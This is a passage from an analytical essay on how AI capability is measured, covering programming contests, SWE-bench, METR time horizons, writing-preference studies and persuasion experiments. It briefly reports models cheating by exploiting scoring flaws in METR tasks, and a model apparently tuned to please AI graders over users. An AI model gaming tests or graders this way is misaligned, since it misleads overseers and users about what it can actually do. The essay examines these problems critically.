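The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, gives a closer look at how much of such a result comes from the model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's entry was in the 49th percentile in 2024 and that its entry a year later ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. In August 2026, a system that Ficek and colleagues built at NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 on the new problems. The human winner scored 498.27, a figure that 24 Chasa's *КМГ* (2026) also reports.

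NVIDIA's system worked on each problem like this:

1. The model wrote 200 candidate programs.
2. The harness grouped similar programs together and submitted ten that differed from one another.
3. The judge returned a score for each part of the problem, and the model used those scores and some of its earlier programs to write 200 more.
4. After four such rounds the model wrote 1,000 programs. The harness ran them on test inputs that the model had helped to create and submitted the ten that looked best.

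The system produced up to 1,800 programs per problem and made 50 submissions from them, the same number that each contestant could make. It used as many as 760 advanced NVIDIA processors at once.

The model's score depended heavily on repeated attempts. When Ficek and colleagues tested it on the 2025 problems with only one program for each, it earned 52.8 per cent of the points, or about 317 out of 600, below the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Human contestants also test and revise their programs, so using feedback is fair, but nobody can write 1,800 programs for each of three problems in five hours. The result with repeated attempts is therefore evidence about the model, harness and hardware together, and Ficek and colleagues describe it as a comparison of systems without equal resources.

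A simpler version of the system, run five times after the contest, scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.7. The live result therefore wasn't a fluke, although the worst of the five runs would have lost to the best student by three points. The organisers did not supervise any of these runs. NVIDIA trained this model specifically for programming contests, which makes it a narrow system.

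Winning doesn't always require so much hardware. In *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*, the start-up Sakana AI says that its agent used $1,300 of computing to finish first in an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 people. This is the company's own account, and the players who reach the finals don't necessarily enter open contests.

The 2026 contests are good evidence that AI systems are superhuman at solving short, fully specified programming problems, if they may use far more computing than a person has. But contests leave out much of what programmers are paid to do, such as deciding what a program should do, writing tests for it and maintaining it for years.

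### Repairing existing code

Most professional programmers spend much of their time changing software that other people wrote. SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests AI systems on this kind of work with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with a real bug report or feature request that the project's developers later resolved.

Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The test proceeds as follows:

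1. The tester restores the program as it was before the developers fixed it and gives the model this code and the bug report.
2. The model writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. The tester applies the patch and runs tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards. These check that the program now handles 29 February.
4. The tester also runs tests that passed both before and after the developers' fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else, such as 28 February.
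5. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench. By the end of 2025 the leading models solved about 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human programmers had screened for OpenAI.

The rise is real, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the screening removed many unclear or unfair tasks and the harness changed. In 2023 a search program chose some files for Claude 2, which then wrote its patch in a single attempt. Later models could explore the whole project, run the code, see what went wrong and try again, as a human programmer would.

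Screening had not removed all the faulty tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned. If those 82 tests always rejected correct patches, even a perfect programmer would score only 83.6 per cent on the full set of 500, so models that solved 80 per cent were close to the highest score that ability alone could earn.

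A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorised the answer, such as a function name that the bug report left out. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which is hard to avoid because the projects and their fixes are public. Gains above about 84 per cent may therefore reflect better recall instead of better programming.

Harder tasks haven't solved the problem. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor, and found that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. OpenAI has an interest in finding such faults because they excuse its models' failures. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified also concentrated on tasks that models failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but not tests that are too lenient, because models can pass those with bad patches.

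People have already solved every task in SWE-bench, so even a flawless version would have the same limit as FrontierMath. The developers who solved the tasks often knew the project well and had no time limit. Comparing a model with individual programmers would therefore require results from people working under the same conditions as the model, which SWE-bench doesn't have. Its tests also can't measure how easy a patch is for other people to understand, which developers consider when deciding whether to accept it.

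### How METR measures time horizons

Percentage scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench are hard to interpret because they depend on how difficult the chosen tasks are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The length of a task is the time skilled people take to complete it.

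METR first pays skilled people to do a range of programming and related tasks and records how long each takes. It then has a model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time that people need for the task, k sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a probability of one half. Fitting the formula is the same as fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of task length.

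Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50 per cent of those that take an hour and 20 per cent of those that take four hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. The odds fall to a quarter each time the tasks become four times as long, so k is 1, and they are even at one hour, so h is one hour. The model's 80 per cent horizon is only 15 minutes, so anyone quoting a horizon needs to give the success rate.

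A model with a one-hour horizon completes half the test tasks that take a programmer an hour, though it may take only a few minutes to do so. It therefore can't do everything that a programmer does in an hour, and the test tasks are not a random sample of a programmer's day.

METR's published estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
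| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 and predate a March correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. In the January table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute for the 80 per cent horizon, are about four months.

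### Where the horizon stops being reliable

By spring 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had few tasks that long. Suppose k is still 1 in the formula and the longest tasks are 20 that each take people 16 hours. A model that solves 18 of them has odds of 9 to 1, which imply a horizon of 144 hours. If it solves 19, the implied horizon is 304 hours. One extra success more than doubles the estimate, and both estimates are far longer than any task the model has attempted.

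Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither is obviously right, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring hasn't done the task but might have been able to do it without cheating. The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, a difference of over four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent rate of growth.

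In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose roughly as METR's method assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

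Some of the rapid growth since GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, may therefore have required less improvement than the multiples suggest. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that model had already passed it.

METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November 2026. Its new measurements added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical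 arguments.

This unevenness probably has something to do with training. Developers can train a model on programming problems by rewarding it whenever its code passes the tests, but they have no equally quick way to check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Tests make programming ability easier both to measure and to improve, so a benchmark of checkable tasks will tend to overstate how capable the models are overall.

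Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do at work. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier and time horizons much shorter. At an 80 per cent success rate, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

Naam is right that results on real work should count for more than results on tidy tests. But employees choose which jobs to give a model, and they probably give a better model harder and vaguer jobs, so success rates could stay the same even as models improve. METR gives every model the same tasks, which avoids this problem but makes the tasks less like real work. Naam's evidence is better for judging what models can be trusted with today, and METR's is better for comparing one model with the next.

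Neither measure has a point at which a model becomes superhuman. METR expresses its results in human time but doesn't compare a model's success rate with that of people working under the same limits. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take people 16 hours, but METR bases those times only on people who finished, so the comparison leaves out how often people fail.

A model's time horizon also depends on whose working speed it is measured against. METR's original study (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as its regular maintainers did. A horizon of five hours for an outsider might therefore be an hour or less for someone who knows the code. This matters to an employer who wants to know which of its staff's tasks a model could take over, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models.

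### Programmers at work

Studies of working programmers avoid artificial tasks, but their results depend heavily on what they count. In July 2026 He and colleagues reported that pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program, were at 2.09 times baseline. In September Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

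Pull requests are easy to count, but they vary widely in size and value. A programmer can double the count by splitting one large change into two, without doing more work. Releases better reflect what users receive, and downloads better reflect what users want, though a new program may be useful to its author even if nobody else downloads it.

A gain of 30 per cent in releases could come from AI that is superhuman at coding or merely helpful, because writing code is only one part of producing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and fix what those users dislike. If writing code used to take 23 per cent of the work and AI reduced that to nothing, the same people could release 30 per cent more software. The increase would be about the same if coding took half the work and AI made it 1.9 times as fast.

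Studies that compare people who have AI with people who don't can't show that AI is better than the best programmer, even if output rises tenfold. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, also makes programmers far more productive, but people don't consider it a superhuman programmer. Testing whether AI is superhuman at programming would require AI systems and leading programmers to do the same jobs separately, with users or maintainers judging the results without knowing who produced them.

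Programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are a poor substitute for measurement. In a randomised experiment that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is no longer good evidence about current models, but the error in people's estimates is more likely to persist.

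METR met the same difficulty on a larger scale when it studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. From other evidence, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

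Outsiders can't fully check that estimate, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that an index built from easily checked tasks could exaggerate the improvement. People at Anthropic told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants, so even a reliable figure would show how much faster researchers work with the models, not how well the models would do the job alone.

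## Measuring writing and persuasion

Nobody can checkmate a novel, verify it in Lean or run it against hidden test cases. Testers who want to know whether an AI system writes better than people have to ask readers what they think of its work, or record what readers do afterwards. They have four main ways of doing this:

| Method | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind preference | Which text do these readers like more when they don't know who wrote it? | Other readers may choose differently |
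| Expert rating | Does the text meet the standards of people trained in the craft? | Experts may share the same training and tastes |
| Commercial success | Will people pay for it? | Price, advertising and the author's name also affect sales |
| Measured effect | Does the text change what readers believe or do? | Bad writing can change minds too |

The commercial figures available so far are weak evidence of quality, although sales seem the most objective measure. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) cites a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon, in which a detection program flagged nearly 20 per cent as largely AI-generated, a share that had risen 41 per cent in a year. This counts books on sale, and someone with a language model can list hundreds without selling any. Publishers also withdraw such books. In March 2026 Hachette pulled the horror novel *Shy Girl*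 after a check flagged about 78 per cent of it as AI-generated, so nobody will learn how well it would have sold.

Most studies hide the author's identity in case it affects readers' judgment. The effect may be small. *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with short fiction, told some readers that a person had written the story, others that AI had, and a third group nothing. Average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and the paper reports no statistically significant difference. But the published statistics imply only about 85 readers per group, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points on each difference, so the experiment could have missed a modest penalty for the AI label.

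### ChatGPT against Chaucer

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a study in which people tended to prefer ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes the method. Porter and Machery chose five fairly short, less familiar poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality. In one experiment, according to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read ten poems and guessed which five were ChatGPT's. They did slightly worse than chance. In the other, readers rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality.

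Of the participants, 90.4 per cent read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that people liked ChatGPT's poems partly because they were easier to understand. Participants complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense than that ChatGPT's didn't. Davis, who considers ChatGPT's poems staggeringly banal, agrees. He suspects that more accessible poets, such as Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost, would have done better.

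The poems were easier to tell apart than the participants' guesses suggest. Nearly all of ChatGPT's had a regular metre, and most used four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. Davis found that a rule based on a few such features correctly classified about 88 per cent of the poems, so the participants evidently didn't know what to look for. One of the "AI" poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, which meant that Chaucer's work appeared in both the human and AI sets.

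Readers made similar choices long before AI. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the authors' names. Some praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, while one said a sonnet by John Donne inspired only disgust. These reactions didn't show that Noyes was the greater poet, and the ChatGPT result should be interpreted with the same caution.

### Trained writers against language models

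*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a more demanding test, in which two kinds of reader judged the work of skilled writers against that of AI. The 28 writers came from leading American creative-writing programmes, and most held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts degree. Each task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. They had no time limit and earned $75 per piece.

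The AI excerpts came from two kinds of model. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same prompt as the writers. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on that author's complete works, leaving out the passage that everyone was trying to recreate. The same 28 writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. Judges saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose AI this often:

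| AI excerpts and judges | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, expert readers | 27% | 29% |
| Prompted models, general readers | 57% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, expert readers | 58% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned models, general readers | 70% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise odds ratios, which make the preferences sound stronger. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose AI 70 per cent of the time, the ordinary odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the odds ratio is about 5.4. The table's first two rows convert the published ratios back into percentages, and the other two give the researchers' own estimates.

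*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to use the same expert judgments, but reports that experts preferred human writing over the prompted models in 82.7 per cent of cases, compared with the 73 per cent implied here. Three experts judged each of the 150 pairs, so the higher figure is probably the share of pairs in which at least two of them chose the human excerpt, which would be 124 of the 150. Counting by majority vote makes a moderate preference look stronger.

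When people and models had the same material, experts clearly preferred the people's writing. Fine-tuning reversed that result, but it also let the models learn from each author's complete works, while the writers received 20 passages. Most of the writers were also early in their careers, and they were imitating someone else's voice. A model would have to write better than Salman Rushdie to be superhuman at writing like him, but nobody compared the quality of the AI passages with that of the original authors' passages, even though those were available.

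The New York Times ran a much larger test in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and that 54 per cent preferred the AI-written text. With that many readers, the result almost certainly reflects what they preferred, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages, so it provides little evidence about writing in general. In *AI or Humans?*, mleddy (2026) notes that an AI model chose the human passages before writing its own versions, and that not all of its choices were especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour people for now.

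### Why experts and general readers disagree

In the prompted condition, experts and general readers ranked the two sides in opposite order. The two groups of judges seem to have been looking for different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the judges' reasons and found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts wrote more about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

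Two groups of readers can agree about every quality of two texts and still rank them differently, because they weight those qualities differently. Suppose everyone gives passage A nine for clarity and four for originality, and passage B five for clarity and eight for originality. A group that gives clarity 70 per cent of the weight and originality 30 per cent scores A at 7.5 and B at 5.9. A group that reverses those weights scores A at 5.5 and B at 7.1.

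Experience probably matters as well, because a phrase that seems fresh to an occasional reader may be one that a writing teacher has often seen. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the more confidently a detection program identified a prompted excerpt as AI-written, the less likely experts were to choose it. General readers showed no such aversion. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the effect on experts. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of AI writing, and the share of AI excerpts that the program detected fell from 97 to 3 per cent. Detection programs may therefore undercount AI-written novels on Amazon.

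The experts agreed with one another more often than general readers did. They scored 0.41 for the quality of the prompted excerpts, compared with 0.08 for general readers, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. Experts may see real differences in quality, or similar courses may have taught them similar tastes. Their verdict is probably the better guide to what a literary magazine would accept, and the general readers' verdict to what the public would enjoy. But general readers agreed so little that a 57 per cent preference is very little help in predicting what any particular reader would like.

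### Longer stories and automated judges

A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a writer can build a plot or a convincing character over 300 pages. Human judges take hours to read longer work, so researchers increasingly use language models to score it.

*From Personas to Plot* (2026) used two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, to mark faults in AI-written stories of 20 and 100 pages and to score the stories against a list of criteria. The researchers then read parts of the stories, without knowing which system had written them or which model had judged them, and found the models' comments generally justified. This suggests that the models made few false complaints, but it's a weak check for missed faults, because a model could pass by correctly marking punctuation errors while overlooking that a story was dull.

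A stricter check is to have people score the same stories independently. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) did this for 15 long stories by three AI writing systems. The automated judge and the human readers ranked the systems in the same order, but the judge's scores were 5.7 points higher on average, out of 100. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.55 overall and 0.38 for style and creativity. With only 15 stories, the true overall correlation could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.83, and the one for style and creativity could be zero. The readers' scores for style and creativity also differed from one another by nine points on average, more than twice the gap between the top two systems in their overall scores.

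Automated judges also become less reliable if models learn to optimize for their scores. Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but it's a good reason to keep checking automated scores against human readers' judgments.

### Novelty, quality and variety

People usually expect creative work to be both new and good. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that quality is especially subjective when a work has entirely new features, and suggests testing related abilities instead, such as producing many distinct ideas. Novelty and quality need separate scores because a text can have one without the other, like a page of random words or a copy of an excellent sonnet.

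Comparing one text with another can't measure how varied a writer's whole output is. Suppose a model writes a superb story about a lighthouse keeper's daughter, and writes nearly the same story for everyone who asks. It might win every blind comparison, but all its stories together would be worth little more than one of them.

Russell and colleagues looked for this kind of sameness in 61,608 stories averaging nearly 5,000 words. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and had five other models write stories from the prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, recorded 304 features of each story, such as how often it jumped in time. The AI stories clustered together, while the human ones were more varied. AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, whereas human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous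 choices. A classifier using only such narrative features, without style, separated human from AI stories with an average F1 score of 93.2 per cent.

These measurements show how the stories differ, but a story with flashbacks isn't necessarily better than one without. The comparison of variety is also uneven, because the human stories came from many authors while each model wrote thousands. Any novelist asked for 10,000 stories would start to repeat herself too. But the models' sameness still matters in practice, because millions of people use the same few models.

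Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, counted ideas instead. They gave models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force, and kept asking each model for another answer until it repeated itself or stopped making sense. One of their two novelty scores works like this:

novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier answer

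If a new answer has a similarity of 0.90 to one the model has already given, its novelty is 0.10. That is below the 0.15 threshold, so the count stops. An AI judge also scored each answer for novelty and coherence.

Models that did well on an existing test of general creativity usually did well on the scientific test too. The correlation was 0.76, so scores on one test accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in the other. OpenAI's models improved on the general test but seemed to level off on the scientific one, where Anthropic's did comparatively better. Extra reasoning helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 18 acceptable answers per question without it and 31 to 35 with it.

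The test is better at measuring how long a model can keep producing ideas than how good those ideas are. An answer needed a coherence score of only 15 out of 100, and it had to differ from the model's earlier answers but could repeat something from a textbook. The main models tested are now old. No people took the test, so it can't show whether any of the models was more creative than a scientist.

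Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, hint that a model can also improve at mathematics while getting worse at writing. Zvi quotes the staff of Every, a 30-person company that tried the model on its own work, calling it "a real step back for writing". Several other users praised its mathematics, and one said it had finished a project that had taken two months with Claude Opus 5.5. This evidence is weak because Every's staff presumably knew which model they were using, and the review gives no blind comparison with the previous version. Another user found Astra much better than Claude models at writing clearly, though that comment was about coding, where clarity matters more than originality.

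### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test than literary merit because it has an observable outcome. If someone's agreement with a policy rises from 40 to 55 out of 100 during a conversation, a researcher can record the change without deciding whether the arguments were well written. Human judgment limits tests of prose much more, because some writing may be better than its readers can recognise.

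Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. They weren't told which they had been talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each shift in opinion with the shift after a chat about something unrelated:

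| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

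The last lead is measured against AI in the same experiment, and the others against an average over three experiments and several models.

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but they improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

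Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A claim of superhuman persuasion therefore needs to state how fast the AI was allowed to write, much as AlphaStar's results at StarCraft II depended on how fast it could act.

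The researchers think the number of factual claims explains the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones did, and people were poor at noticing which claims were false. But the restriction reduced length, speed and claims together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one. The chat software may also have widened the gap, because it stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply.

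In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the top of that range, Claude would have been less than twice as effective. The 14.7 pence difference is more certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4 pence.

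Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

These results are the best evidence in this area that AI outperforms experts, but they don't quite establish that it outperforms everyone. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. But each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so the statistical method pulled individual estimates towards the group's average. This adjustment is sensible with so little data, but it could hide one exceptional person. Without it, three estimates were significantly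 above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

Researchers also have no world ranking of persuaders from which to recruit the best. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators, salespeople, politicians or anyone who already has the audience's trust might do better than the people they tested. People may also be more persuasive by voice or in person. The experiments support a claim about typed conversations between strangers, with paid participants and low stakes.

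### How to test for a superhuman novelist

A comparable test for fiction would have to use whole books and the best available writers. It could work like this:

1. Fix the model, its harness and its computing budget. Allow no human editing, and disclose whether the developers trained it on the competitors' earlier books.
2. Commission new novels from 20 leading writers, some chosen for their prizes and some for their sales. Give them two years and let them choose their subjects, so that the test isn't about imitation.
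3. Have the system write 20 novels, one to set against each of theirs, and don't let anyone discard the weak ones.
4. Give all 40 books to the same copy-editors and remove the authors' names. Ask readers afterwards whether they recognised anyone.
5. Assign complete books at random to regular novel readers and to a separate panel of critics, editors and novelists. Record who gives up.
6. Offer readers a choice between another book by the same author and its price in cash. Repeat the whole comparison with other readers who know which books are by AI.
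7. Measure how much the system's novels resemble one another, and compare that with the novels of a single prolific author as well as with the 20 commissioned books.
8. Write down the passing standard in advance. For the full superhuman claim, the system should beat every one of the novelists with both panels, since beating their average isn't enough.

Paying people to read novels would be expensive. A test needs about 780 readers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true preference of 55 per cent. Two 90,000-word novels take about 12 hours to read, so each matchup would need more than 9,000 hours of reading, or about $140,000 at $15 an hour. Detecting a preference of 60 per cent would take only about 200 readers. Each matchup would still compare only one book from each side, so the result could reflect an unusually bad book by a good novelist.

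People could still disagree about what a clear result meant. If the system won with general readers and lost with critics, some people would trust one panel and some the other, and the fairest description would say which group preferred its work. The test also leaves out dead novelists. Their classics couldn't be used instead, because readers would recognise the books and the model would have trained on them. Some books, such as *Moby-Dick*, take decades to become widely admired, and no study can run that long. People who value a novel partly because another person lived through something and chose to write about it could also reject the test, because a blind comparison hides whether a person wrote the book.

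## Building a profile of strengths and weaknesses across domains

A win at chess, a verified proof or a story that readers prefer is evidence about only one domain. To judge how broad a system's abilities are, testers have to compare each result with a human baseline and set the comparisons side by side. The shape of the resulting capability profile depends mostly on which domains the testers choose to include before any testing.

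### Three kinds of list

Testers can list mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the tasks for which people actually use AI. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare all three. (Morris also led the Levels of AGI paper.)

Psychologists have sorted human mental abilities into ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to fit on one chart. Testers who work from such a list have to check abilities that no customer has asked about, so it is the best of the three for finding gaps. But psychologists drew it up for people, so it may omit things that machines can do and people can't, and a high score may mean less for a model. Someone who does well on tests of working memory can usually follow a complicated argument, but researchers have yet to show that the same is true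 of models.

Users find practical skills easier to interpret, and developers already have benchmarks for many of them. But there are many skills to cover. O*NET, a US government database, lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart, ESCO, lists about 14,000 skills. Anyone who shortens the list has to justify what they leave out and update the list as jobs change.

A list of tasks based on use gives most weight to whatever people most often ask models to do. Morris and colleagues point out that such a list will always lag behind events, and that the value of a task varies with time and place. The list also makes models look better than they are, because people soon stop asking a model to do things it does badly, and its worst failures disappear from the data.

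### Whoever picks the tasks picks the verdict

A common objection to all such lists is that whoever compiles them can get any answer they like by choosing the right tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this point mathematically. It defines a system's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from a stated mix, within stated limits on time, memory and other resources, so a claim of generality that leaves out the mix has no definite meaning.

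For example, suppose a system solves 90 per cent of text problems and 30 per cent of visual ones. It would score 78 per cent on a test that is four-fifths text and one-fifth visual, and 42 per cent if those proportions were reversed.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change to the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. This result concerns a pass-or-fail verdict, and average scores are more stable. If a tester replaces 1 per cent of the tasks, a system's average score can move by at most one percentage point, though that is enough to fail a system that had passed by half a point.

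Whether current AI systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is better evidence about the definitions than about today's models.

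In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester said in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that GPT-6 Astra meets a definition of AGI the firm had published 13 months earlier. Publishing the definition first counts in Forrester's favour, because nobody could have tailored it to Astra's results. But the article also says that today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months, which would be a serious failure under a definition that includes long-term memory.

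The objection holds for borderline cases like this one, but it doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. If one system scores higher than another in every domain on the list, it ranks higher whatever weights the testers choose. If testers publish a score for each domain, readers can also apply their own weights.

### Are people a good yardstick?

Most lists take human abilities as the model of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, consider this a mistake. They argue that evolution made people good at a limited range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we don't notice what we can't do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom we call brilliant at chess because he beats other people, though he, like every human, plays badly by a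 computer's standards. They consider it circular to define generality in human terms and then treat people as the perfect example of it.

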